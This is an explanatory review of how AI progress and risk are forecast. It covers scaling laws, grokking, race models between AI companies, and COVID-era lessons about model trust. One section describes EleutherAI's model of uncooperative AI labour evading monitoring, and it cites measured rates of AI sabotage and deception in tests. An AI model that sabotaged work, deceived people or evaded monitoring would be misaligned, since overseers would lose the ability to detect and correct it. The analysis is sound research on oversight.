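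Experiments that change the data can distinguish between the explanations, but the existing experiments aren't decisive. The exponents that Cagnetta and colleagues predict for their two collections differ by only 0.044, with a combined standard error of about 0.03. Barkeshli and colleagues found larger differences, but mostly in two-layer networks with short contexts. Liu and Gore suggest that several theories may be right at different stages, with the data determining the exponent early in training and softmax determining it later. If so, a curve fitted only to the early stage would overestimate the loss later in training. Using a thousand times more data divides the data term of the loss by 3.6 if the exponent is 0.185, but by 10 if it is 1/3.

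A correct theory would also reduce the ambiguity of the fits in the previous section. If it fixed both exponents at 1/3, only three of the standard law's five parameters would need fitting. The theory would supply two numbers that the curve can't, as the doctors' estimate supplied the infectious period in the epidemic. If the exponents were wrong, the forecast would look more precise but be no more accurate.

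Simon and colleagues say that no framework can yet reliably predict the exponents in advance across realistic settings. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, a review for physicists by Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), also describes a substantial gap between what theorists can prove and what works in practice.

### A sudden change with a gradual cause

Mechanistic theories have added more where the curve appears to jump. In grokking, a small network quickly memorises its training examples but does little better than chance on new ones. After much more training on the same examples, its accuracy on new ones rises sharply. Someone who had fitted a curve to that accuracy before the rise would have predicted that it would stay low.

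Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out what such a network had learned. Its task was modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. The network turns each number into a rotation and combines the rotations. On the clock, 9 is a turn of 270° and 5 is a turn of 150°, and together they make 420°, which points in the same direction as 60°, or 2 o'clock. To combine the turns, the network uses trigonometric identities such as

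cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

It does this at several frequencies, meaning that it uses several clocks on which the numbers are spaced differently.

Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the circuit used, so they could measure it separately from the rest of the network. They calculated one loss after removing all the other frequencies, which shows how well the circuit works alone. They calculated another after removing only the circuit's frequencies, which shows how well the network does without it. Both losses changed steadily before the test accuracy jumped, so the circuit had been growing throughout the plateau, alongside the memorised answers.

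The researchers could give this explanation only after training, because they needed the finished network to know which frequencies to keep. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, notes that researchers usually derive such measures from the mechanism at the end of training and then apply them to earlier stages. The most complete demonstration of this is in grokking. A developer could build a measure from one model and use it to monitor the next, but it would work only if the next model solved the problem in the same way.

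### Singular learning theory

Reverse engineering shows how the circuit grew, but not why training leads to it rather than to the memorised answers. Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, offers a general answer. In a neural network, many settings of the weights produce the same behaviour. The theory uses the local learning coefficient, λ, to measure how freely the weights can vary around a trained solution. The volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks in proportion to ε^λ as ε gets smaller.

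If a model has two weights, u and v, and its loss is u² + v², the settings with a loss below ε form a disc with an area of πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is instead (u + v)², any change in u can be cancelled by an opposite change in v. The settings with a loss below ε then form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, and λ is ½. Dividing ε by 100 divides the disc's area by 100 but the strip's width by only 10. When λ is lower, the data constrain the weights less, and the solution counts as simpler in the theory.

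A Bayesian learner, which weighs every setting of the weights by how well it explains the data, gives a solution a total weight of roughly

e^(−nL) × n^(−λ),

where n is the number of training examples and L is the average loss on them. If two solutions fit equally well but their λs differ by 2, then with 1,000 examples the learner favours the simpler one by about 1,000², or a million to one. If the simpler solution fits slightly worse, the preference can switch as the data grow. With a difference of 0.01 in loss and 50 in λ, the learner prefers the simpler solution up to about 54,500 examples and the more complex one after that. This is how the theory can produce sudden changes.

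*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies this reasoning to grokking and derives λ exactly for a simple type of network. The memorised answers and the general method both fit the training examples, so the theory favours whichever has the lower λ. But in grokking the number of examples stays fixed while training continues, and the Bayesian formula doesn't include training steps, so it can explain which solution should win but not when.

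Researchers have since estimated λ in language models with up to 6.9 billion weights and in a reward model with 9 billion. The usual method samples sets of weights near the trained ones and averages their loss. However, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) found in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* that, at this scale, the standard samples move each weight by several times its own size, enough to change the model's predictions.

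They also compared the theory with a known mechanism, using Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion weights and 154 saved versions from its training. The task was to close nested brackets correctly. They altered parts of the model, observed the effects, and identified a five-stage circuit that tracks the brackets. They then measured how tightly the task constrained each of the model's 144 components, and how much removing each component's output changed the predictions.

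Between consecutive saved versions, changes in the two measures had a median rank correlation of 0.51, where 1 would mean that they ranked the components in the same order. Much of this correlation came from a trend shared across the whole model, so it is weaker evidence of when a particular component took on its role. The measure of constraint used here is also the average curvature of the loss, which researchers can calculate without singular learning theory. Because the comparison uses changes over the same interval, it doesn't show that the geometry of the loss gives advance warning.

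No theory appears to have predicted a safety-relevant change in a large model before anyone saw it. The theory of learning rates makes advance predictions about large models, but these are about how to train the models. Cagnetta and colleagues predicted the average loss of small models, which is a poor guide to rare behaviour. Simon and colleagues list rigorous foundations for AI safety as a goal of their programme, not as a result.

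Ji and colleagues chose brackets because the correct method is known, including the value of every intermediate step, so they could check whether they had found the real circuit. Even so, Pythia-1B gets only about 60% of the closing brackets right. Researchers have no comparable list of correct steps for a behaviour such as deceiving users.

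## Where do the numbers in a mechanistic model come from?

Researchers who study training can often get a missing number by training another small network. Nobody can rerun the AI industry, so people who model its future have to get their numbers in other ways.

Modellers can measure some parameters directly, such as a city's population from a census. They can estimate others from data, calibrate them to a target, or assume them. Calibrated numbers are easy to mistake for evidence because they come from a calculation, often with several decimal places, but they can't be more reliable than their targets.

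### A race with borrowed numbers

The race model by Gan has the same basic conflict between speed and safety as the purely theoretical race games, but it also gives dates and probabilities. Three companies race from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI, which outperforms the best human experts at practically every cognitive task. Each company divides its compute between customers, capability research and safety research. Capability F rises from 0 at the first milestone to 1 at the second:

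dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK)

K is the company's compute, x is the share it puts into capability research, and φ(F) is how productive research is at capability level F. Compute doubles every six months. φ is ten times as high at the second milestone as at the first, because better AI speeds up research.

Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces the hazard:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

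Here h is the danger of using AI of a given capability, and k is the danger of creating more capable AI whose properties nobody knows yet. A catastrophe at any one of the three companies ruins all three. If 5% of compute goes to safety research for a year, S rises by 1.03, which cuts the hazard at every later stage to 36% of what it would have been.

If there is no catastrophe, one company wins a prize that represents commercial leadership. Each month of head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ is the contest sensitivity. Gan's value for κ is 0.075, so a company a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins 55% of the time.

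The equation for capability determines how much a company delays its arrival at the second milestone by doing less research. Getting there takes a fixed total of research, so if T is the number of months it takes, the quantity

√x × (2^(T/12) − 1)

is the same for every research share x. At full speed, x is 0.5 and T is 18, which gives 1.293. If the company halves its research share to 0.25, then

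2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.293/√0.25 = 3.586

and T is 22.1 months. Halving the share adds only four months because the company's compute keeps growing, so it reaches each later stage with more compute than it would have had at full speed.

Most of the numbers that determine the results come from elsewhere or are assumptions:

| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Time at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project's example |
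| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project's example |
| Chance of catastrophe with regulation | 40% | AI Futures Project's example |
| Compute used for capability research | 50% | Assumed |
| Prize as a share of the companies' total value | 50% | Assumed |
| Doubling time of compute | 6 months | Assumed |
| Safety knowledge gained per year | 1.03 | Calibrated to the 40% |
| Contest sensitivity κ | 0.075 per month | Calibrated to the 50% research share |

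The example comes from *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals for regulation by the AI Futures Project. The project wrote that it was highly uncertain about both the speed of progress and the difficulty of making AI safe, and gave the figures "for the sake of example". Compute growth is one of the few inputs that readers can compare with a measurement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months.

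The AI Futures Project's 40% was for a system in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan's model has no assessors, so Gan also had to assume that the 40% would result from a 12-month pause at the Automated Coder, during which safety research continues but compute doesn't grow. That assumption determines how quickly safety knowledge accumulates in the model, and therefore how much a delay is worth. If safety knowledge didn't accumulate at all, a delay would only add months of danger, and nobody in the model would want to slow down.

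### Solving for the contest

Gan sets the contest sensitivity by working backwards from the companies' behaviour. The value of a month, V, is the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard. Racing companies settle on the research share at which

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate and π is the prize's share of their total value. The discount rate is multiplied by N because each company counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The last term is the gain from taking the prize from rivals.

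At a research share of 50%, V is 8.3% a month. With three companies and a discount rate of 0.25%, Nr is 0.75%. If companies do choose 50%, the other 7.5% must come from the contest. With π at 0.5, κ is then 0.075.

The calculation shows how strong competition would have to be if the other numbers were right and companies chose to put half their compute into research. It isn't evidence that competition drives the race. The calibration also can't separate κ from π, because only their product appears in the equation. If the prize (π) were 25% of the total value, κ would be 0.15, and a year's lead would multiply a company's odds by 6. If the prize were 75%, κ would be 0.05, and the same lead would multiply the odds by only 1.8.

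This ambiguity affects the disagreement between Amodei and Mowshowitz about how rivals respond when one company holds back. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down too if the prize is more than half of the total value, and by speeding up if it is less than half. Gan assumes it is exactly half, in which case rivals don't respond to a small slowdown. Knowing how much research the companies do when they race wouldn't settle which case is right.

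### What the race model predicts

Gan compares the race with a common rule that holds every company to the same research share, set to maximize the companies' joint value. This value excludes losses to everyone else.

| | Research share | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
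| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Even a research share of 0.06% is not a complete halt, because compute grows about 2,900-fold in 69 months if it keeps doubling every six months. The 69-month figure therefore depends on nearly six years of uninterrupted growth. Cunningham and colleagues note that shortages of power and capital could slow that growth.

Removing the prize for speed closes 91% of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule. But if companies first have to count all the danger they create, removing the prize closes only the remaining 39%. Because the two forces multiply each other, no single way of dividing the gap between them is correct. Gan also reports the average of the two percentages, 65%.

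Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. They agreed to internal controls, internal teams to check them, outside auditors and oversight by board committees, but not to any limit on speed. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race. This follows almost directly from how the model represents the accord. Companies can still choose their research share, and the rewards for speed don't change, so no choice of numbers would make the accord work as a speed limit. An auditor whose findings held up a release could slow a company down, but the model doesn't include this.

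Audits could still reduce the risk by making companies do more safety work. If every company put 25% of its compute into safety research instead of 5%, the racing companies would raise their capability research to 75% of their compute, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. Adding a common rule on speed would lower the chance to 4.1%.

### When the calibration fails

For some inputs, such as a chance of catastrophe at full speed below about 12%, no value of κ makes companies choose a 50% research share. At 10%, the value of a month is 0.63%, which is less than the 0.75% that companies gain from speed even without a contest, so they would put more than half their compute into research with no prize. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5% to 10%. Those estimates cover all futures, and the risk in a full-speed race should be higher,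 but the calibration can still fail at risk levels that many researchers find plausible.

The calibration also fails if progress at full speed takes less than about 13 months. In a nine-month race, each month at a given level of capability is so dangerous that hurrying through can be safer. A company whose rivals chose 50% would then do better either to nearly stop or to put everything it could into research. The AI Futures Model's published medians for this period run from 9 to 18 months, so the calibration fails for part of that range.

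Some conclusions are more robust. In every case Gan reports, racing companies go faster than a common rule would allow, and this follows from the algebra as long as V rises with the research share. If a full-speed race would take 36 months, development under the common rule takes 84 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 4%. If the risk at full speed is 25%, the common rule still reduces it to about 4%. A company that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule does. When one company cuts its research share to 0.06%, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk is 57%.

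The claim that the contest matters more than the unshared danger is less robust, because the contest's average share of the gap falls from 65% to 44% at a full-speed risk of 25%. The effect of adding competitors also depends on how the model assigns hazard. If more companies share a fixed total hazard, each races at least as hard as before. If each new company adds its own hazard, the total risk still rises in Gan's calculations, but each company may do less research.

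### Two pools of AI labour

In 2026, EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, published a model of whether people can keep control of AI systems that help build their own successors. The model divides the work these systems do into a cooperative pool and an uncooperative one. Behaviour counts as uncooperative if a sufficiently mature later audit would flag it and it tends to reproduce itself in the next generation of systems. Cooperative behaviour also reproduces itself.

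Let u be the uncooperative share of AI labour. It moves towards the uncooperative share of new production, which is

(1 − f) × [k(1 − u + h) + ru] / F.

The leakage k is the fraction of human and cooperative AI effort that accidentally produces uncooperative systems. The ratio of human to AI labour is h, and r is how well uncooperative labour reproduces itself compared with cooperative labour. Developers find and fix a fraction f of uncooperative behaviour, and F is total production.

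The fraction they find is m/(m + e), where m is a stock of monitoring and e a stock of evasion. People and cooperative AI add to m. Uncooperative AI adds to e, which also grows as AI systems become more complex. Both stocks are quantities in the equations, with no description of how monitoring or evasion is done.

The model measures time by how much AI labour has grown, rather than in months. Faster AI progress therefore moves the industry along the same path more quickly.

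Nobody has measured leakage. EleutherAI solves for it by assuming that the uncooperative share is in equilibrium today, so that developers remove uncooperative labour exactly as fast as it appears. It assumes that AI speeds up developers by 20%, so human labour is five times AI labour and total production is 6. It puts the uncooperative share at 5% and the fraction that developers find and fix at 28%. Ignoring the small amount of work that output filters destroy, equilibrium requires

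0.05 = 0.72 × (5.95k + 0.05) / 6,

which gives k = 0.062. If the uncooperative share is actually rising, the true leakage is higher.

The 5% is itself the result of a calculation. Google DeepMind found sabotage in 2% to 3% of simulated coding and research tasks, while OpenAI's monitors reported deception rates of 4.8% for an older model and 1.6% for a newer one. EleutherAI chose 2.5% as the observed rate and assumed that developers notice half of all uncooperative behaviour, which doubles it to 5%. The main inputs have quite different kinds of support:

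| Input | Central value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Observed uncooperative behaviour | 2.5% | Measured, but mostly in other settings |
| Time to halve a known problem | 4 months | Estimated from Anthropic's audits |
| Leakage from people | 0.062 | Calibrated to the assumed equilibrium |
| Leakage from cooperative AI | 0.062 | Assumed to equal leakage from people |
| Share of uncooperative behaviour noticed | 50% | Assumed, with weak evidence for 30% to 90% |
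| Advantage of evasion over monitoring | 2 | Assumed |
| Relative reproduction of uncooperative AI, r | 1 | Assumed |

No direct data exist for the last four. EleutherAI says it has no strong reason to prefer a value of 2 over 10 for the advantage of evasion. The evidence on how much developers notice comes from artificial monitoring tests and from cybersecurity, where organisations detect about 43% of breaches themselves.

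With the central values, the uncooperative share settles at about 25%, above EleutherAI's 10% threshold for high risk. Halving the leakage from AI brings it just under 10%. The share falls by more than half because a smaller uncooperative pool also produces less evasion, so developers find and fix more of what remains. Either tripling the monitoring effort or fixing known problems six times as fast would also bring the share below 10%.

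Ordinary uncertainty about the measurements can change the outcome. EleutherAI considers observed rates from 1% to 5% plausible. Repeating the equilibrium calculation with a rate of 1% gives a leakage of 0.025, which would keep the uncooperative share below 10% if the other central values were right. A rate of 5% gives a leakage of 0.12, twice the central estimate.

An even larger uncertainty is how much misbehaviour reproduces itself. EleutherAI assumes that all of it does, although it says this is not true today and only expects it to become more true. If a tenth did, the uncooperative share would end up at about 1.5% instead of 25%.

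EleutherAI also drew seven parameters at random from wide ranges, and 35% of the simulations stayed below 10%. That result depends on the ranges, which EleutherAI chose partly by judgement, so it is not the probability of keeping control. The equations are meant for a small uncooperative pool and leave out what might happen with a large one, such as open conflict between the pools or developers moving resources into safety. The 25% is therefore better read as a failure to stay below 10% than as a forecast of the eventual share.

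The model is still useful for deciding what to measure. EleutherAI suggests keeping old AI systems and auditing them again with newer methods. If repeated audits of the same system stop finding more misbehaviour, the final rate is an estimate of the true one. Comparing it with the rate from the original audit shows how much developers missed. This estimate would come late, but it would be closer to a measurement than the assumed 50% it replaces.

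### One data set, two answers

The identifiability problem from the epidemic also affects attempts to measure whether compute can replace researchers. If AI took over the work of human researchers, making research labour almost unlimited while the compute for experiments stayed fixed, progress could speed up enormously or stall for lack of compute.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Above 1, a company can make up for scarce compute with more labour, and the two are substitutes. Below 1, they are complements, and the scarce one holds back the other. A common formula for research effort, with compute K and labour L weighted equally, is

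effort = (½K^s + ½L^s)^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ.

If K stays at 1 and L rises from 1 to 100, effort grows about 30-fold when σ is 2, but only about twofold when σ is 0.5, where no amount of extra labour could more than double it.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They used the fact that companies trying to keep costs down will use more of whatever becomes relatively cheap:

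log(K/L) = constant + σ × log(wage / price of compute)

If wages double relative to the price of compute, companies use four times as much compute per worker when σ is 2, but only 1.4 times as much when σ is 0.5. The estimate of σ from these data is 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption. They supposed that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the leading models, rather than compute as such, so each experiment needs more compute as those models grow. This adds training compute to the regression, and the estimate of σ becomes −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

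The same history supports both answers because compute became much cheaper relative to wages while the leading models became much larger. Companies used more compute per worker, which looks like substitution if they wanted compute itself. But if they wanted experiments near the size of the leading models, they were spending more on something whose cost had risen faster than wages.

The second regression fits better, accounting for 98% of the variation compared with 86%, but this is weak evidence for it. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. Training compute therefore appears on both sides of the second regression, which almost guarantees a close fit. The assumption also means every company could run the same number of large experiments every year, so an analyst can't learn from the data how companies respond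 when that number changes.

Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into the final training runs of released models. If training compute means those final runs, research used about nine times as much compute as training, not a third as much. An error of the same size in every year would change only the regression's constant, but if the ratio of research to training compute changed over time, it could distort both estimates of σ.

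The first estimate of σ, 2.58, is also uncertain because it depends on how the price of compute is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price differently, the estimate fell to 0.89. They describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar, but a σ below 1 would make compute a bottleneck. With a standard error of 0.10, though, 0.89 can't be distinguished from 1.

A related problem affects estimates of how much AI software improves when research effort increases. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that these estimates come from a period when compute was also growing rapidly. Some software improvements work well only with a lot of compute, so crediting all the progress to research would overstate what additional research could achieve if compute stopped growing.

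Cunningham and colleagues, whose group includes Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings on substitution inconclusive. In their own model, they avoid guessing a parameter for which they have almost no evidence, namely how much research effort rises as AI becomes more capable. They calculate instead how large it would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or compute. The condition is

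return to research × gain in research effort × 6.5 > 1,

where 6.5 comes from the relation between training compute and Epoch AI's capability index. They set the return to research at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Each extra point on the index would then have to raise research effort by at least 15%.

For comparison, the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's employees reported came after a gain of about 16 points, an uplift of about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the reported uplift is probably too high, but also that the uplift per point has been growing, so the average could understate its current value. The threshold also depends on the other inputs, and would be 31% if the return to research were 0.5 instead of 1.

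Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies test whether compute and labour are substitutes by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of each. Some teams would then have many researchers and little compute, a combination that may never have occurred in the industry's history. The experiment would be expensive, though replacing some of the people with AI agents would make it cheaper. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. Their answers would be informed guesses, so a modeller who used them would still be calibrating to someone's judgement.

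## Which kind of model can be trusted when conditions or policies change?

A regulator considering a new rule wants to know how AI companies would behave under conditions none of them has faced. Economists had the same problem with tax and monetary policy, and the best-known argument for using a mechanistic model comes from Robert Lucas's 1976 paper *Econometric Policy Evaluation*. Lucas argued that people's decisions depend partly on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy can change a relation that was fitted to their past behaviour.

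Economists call this the Lucas critique. Their usual example is inflation. For years, unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high, and some economists concluded that a government could create more jobs by accepting more inflation. But when a firm's prices rise, it hires more people only while it mistakes general inflation for stronger demand for its own products. Once people expect inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and the extra jobs disappear. In the 1970s, the United States had both high inflation and high unemployment. Lucas wanted economists to model people's goals and constraints, which a new policy should not change, and to work out their behaviour from those.

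### A minimum testing period

Suppose AI companies cut safety testing short when a rival has just released a model. There is too little public data to measure this, so the numbers here are invented. A company tests for 30 days in quiet times and for 10 days after a rival's release. An analyst who fits a line to the records gets

days of testing = 30 − 20R,

where R is 1 after a rival's release and 0 otherwise. The government then requires at least 21 days. The analyst raises the 10 to 21, leaves the 30 alone, and predicts that a rival's release will now shorten testing by nine days.

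A mechanistic model starts from the company's reasons for stopping. Suppose that after T days another day of testing is worth v/T to the company, because the first days find the most problems, and that each day of delay costs it c in lost business. The company stops when the two are equal, at

T = v/c.

If v is 60, a cost of 2 in quiet times and 6 after a rival's release reproduces the 30 and 10 days of testing. But the rule also binds rivals, and a company that knows they can't rush out their next models loses less by waiting. If the cost after a rival's release falls from 6 to 2.5, the company tests for 24 days, which is more than the law requires. Companies might also treat the legal minimum as proof that they have been careful enough, and stop at 21 days even in quiet times.

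| | Quiet times | After a rival's release |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 30 days | 10 days |
| Fitted line, with a minimum of 21 | 30 days | 21 days |
| The rule also eases the pressure from rivals | 30 days | 24 days |
| Companies treat the minimum as enough | 21 days | 21 days |

The three predictions are equally consistent with the records from before the rule. A relation between days of testing and problems found, fitted to those records, could fail once the rule applies. If a company used to put ten people on testing for 10 days and now puts five on it for 21, the time has doubled but the amount of work has hardly changed.

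People who design such rules already think about how developers would adapt. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes that a company file a digital fingerprint of each new model version with an auditor, then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed period. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. The company could keep training during the wait; otherwise, annawang argues, it would have a reason to set aside fewer versions for testing.

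The gap between American and Chinese AI models may also depend on policy. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the American models. Chinese developers train on the outputs of those models, for example, and copy methods that have already worked. If American companies held each new model back for six months, China's lag behind the released American models might hardly change, because Chinese developers would also lose about six months of new models to learn from. A forecast that simply extended the Chinese trend would miss this effect and predict that China would almost catch up with the released models.

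### The case for keeping the trend

A mechanistic model stays reliable after a policy change only if it includes the right causes and its parameters stay the same. In the testing example, the cost of delay changed, and the earlier records don't show by how much. An analyst who had kept it at 6 would have predicted 21 days, the same as the fitted line. A model can also fail because it leaves out a cause. For example, Gan's conclusion that the White House Accord won't slow the race comes from a model in which an audit can't delay a release.

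A steady trend, however, may already include changes that a modeller would leave out. In 2022, someone listing the causes of AI progress would have thought of chips, spending and better algorithms, but probably not reasoning models. METR's trend line for the time horizon included the average effect of past new methods, so it would keep working if new ones arrived at a similar rate. Horizons kept growing exponentially after reasoning models appeared, though about twice as fast as the original line predicted.

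The Lucas critique gives a reason to distrust a fitted relation after a policy change, but it doesn't show that a particular mechanistic model will do better. That depends on how well modellers can identify the causes that matter, and epidemiologists have more evidence on this than AI researchers do.

### Forecasting COVID-19

During the COVID-19 pandemic, some teams used mechanistic models and others used fitted ones to forecast the same quantities while policies and behaviour kept changing. One of the most widely used early forecasts in the United States came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle, which fitted a bell-shaped curve to daily deaths. In early April 2020 it forecast about 60,000 American deaths by August. The count passed 60,000 before the end of April and was above 150,000 by early August.

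A symmetrical bell curve falls as fast as it rose. The institute had taken the curve's shape from places where deaths had already peaked, at first mainly Wuhan, where a strict lockdown had ended the outbreak. American restrictions were looser and varied by state, so deaths fell slowly and then rose again, which a symmetrical curve with a single peak can't reproduce. This was close to the failure Lucas described, because the curve came from one policy and the forecast was for another. In May the institute added an epidemic mechanism to its model.

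The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which began collecting teams' weekly forecasts in April 2020, allows a broader comparison. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 28 models on their forecasts of weekly deaths over 79 weeks. Each forecast gave ranges as well as a central number. For a 95% range, the score is the width of the range plus 40 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it, and lower is better. If a team forecasts 100 to 200 deaths and 210 people die, it scores 100 + 40 × 10 = 500. A range of 80 to 220 would have scored 140, because it includes the outcome.

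Cramer and colleagues combined such scores across several ranges and compared them with a baseline whose central forecast was that deaths would stay at last week's level. A relative error below 1 beats that baseline. These are some of the results for forecasts one to four weeks ahead:

| Forecast | Type | Relative error | Outcomes inside the 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | Combination of all eligible models | 0.61 | 90% |
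| UMass-MechBayes | Mechanistic | 0.63 | 93% |
| BPagano-RtDriven | Mechanistic | 0.77 | 72% |
| CMU-TimeSeries | Fitted | 0.78 | 77% |
| RobertWalraven-ESG | Fitted, lopsided bell curve | 1.13 | 51% |
| UMich-RidgeTfReg | Fitted, regression | 1.18 | 63% |
| UCLA-SuEIR | Mechanistic | 1.37 | 31% |

The best single model and the worst in this table are both mechanistic. Cramer and colleagues found both mechanistic and fitted models among the top performers, and this was still true in the later hub. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* lists time-series, machine-learning and epidemiological models among that hub's best individual forecasters of hospital admissions.

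The better mechanistic models didn't rely on a mechanism alone. BPagano's model used epidemic equations, but it forecast changes in the reproduction number from how that number had changed earlier in the pandemic. Its designer had in effect used a fitted trend for the part of the mechanism that reflects people's behaviour.

Most models did better at longer horizons relative to a baseline that assumed no change. One week ahead, 11 models had a lower average error than the baseline, and four weeks ahead, 19 did. Absolute errors still grew by about 76% between one week and four. Two teams forecast 20 weeks ahead for all 50 states, and their errors at that horizon were 2.9 to 4 times as large as at one week, mostly because the teams underestimated how far deaths could rise. When a trend turned, models of all kinds tended to react late, forecasting too few deaths as a wave grew and too many as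 it declined.

Cases were harder to predict than deaths, which follow cases with a delay. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* (Chharia, Jeevan and colleagues, 2024) found that about two-thirds of models did worse four weeks ahead than an assumption of no change. Epidemiological and machine-learning models had almost the same average errors in the first three waves (31% and 32%, 45% and 44%, and 63% for both). In the fourth wave, from July 2021 to January 2022, when Omicron arrived, the average error was 92% for epidemiological models and 44% for machine-learning models. An epidemic model depends heavily on its estimate of how fast the virus spreads, and a new variant changes that speed. But individual models varied widely, and six of the 17 that beat both simple baselines in that wave were epidemiological.

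The combined forecast did well on deaths because it was rarely far wrong. It was the only one that beat the baseline in every location, although it was the best forecast less often than any other model. In the period that *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* covers, the hub took the median of all the submitted forecasts, so one extreme forecast had little effect. But a median can't correct an error that most of the models share, and the combined forecast was late at turning points too.

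These results don't show how much a mechanism adds to accuracy. Teams changed their models over time, and the hub had no experiments in which a team ran the same model with and without a given feature. The hub also didn't ask teams to predict the effects of hypothetical policy changes, such as a state closing its schools.

### Forecasts that depend on a policy

A second group, the Scenario Modeling Hub, began addressing such questions in December 2020. It gave every team the same assumptions about matters such as vaccination and distancing, and the teams projected the epidemic months ahead under each scenario. Its evaluation covered February 2021 to November 2022 and, as *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions* notes, took into account whether the scenarios had been plausible. It would be unfair to fault a projection for differing from what happened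 if the conditions it assumed didn't occur.

Howerton and colleagues (2023) evaluated the scenarios and found that they stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average, until an unexpected variant made their assumptions wrong. While the assumptions held, the combined projection was more reliable than any single model, and its ranges contained the outcome about as often as they should.

This is good evidence that mechanistic models can project several months ahead when given the right conditions, but weaker evidence that they can predict the effects of policies. Suppose a model projects 10,000 deaths with faster vaccination and 15,000 without it. If vaccination speeds up and 10,000 people die, the first projection was right, but nobody observes the second. The estimate a health minister needs, that faster vaccination saves 5,000 lives, therefore remains untested.

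### When AI does the research

For AI progress, the change in conditions may come from the technology itself. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) puts a small mechanism under METR's trend. The time horizon depends on computing power and algorithms, and researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also take computing power. A common way to write this is

growth rate of A = C^λ / A^β,

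where A is the quality of the algorithms, C is computing power, λ is the benefit from more of it, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. For A to grow at a steady rate, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast, so

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of C.

If computing power grew half as fast, algorithms would also improve half as fast, and the time horizon's doubling time would rise from 3.6 months to 7.2 months. METR's line can't predict this slowdown because its only input is the date.

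The paper calls its assumption about research contestable. It rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own algorithms ever faster without more computing power. To see what changes, let AI add to research in proportion to (CA)^μ, where CA is effective compute. The steady rate is then

growth rate of A = (λ + μ)/(β − μ) × growth rate of C.

Suppose λ and β are both 0.5. Without help from AI (μ = 0), algorithms improve as fast as computing power grows. When μ is 0.2, they improve 2.3 times as fast as computing power grows, and effective compute grows 1.7 times as fast as it does when μ is 0. As μ approaches 0.5, the steady growth rate rises without limit. Above 0.5, progress keeps accelerating even if computing power stays constant.

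Data from years when AI did almost none of the research contain almost no information about μ. A line fitted to those years could match every point and still be useless for predicting the next few years. A mechanistic model can include the feedback, but the modeller has to guess its strength, and the results depend heavily on such guesses. In most simulations of METR's eight-parameter model, AI becomes between 1,000 and 10 million times as efficient by 2035. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* starts at the point where AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems that think 30 times as fast. No company has worked under such conditions, and Forethought acknowledges that guesswork strongly influences its results.

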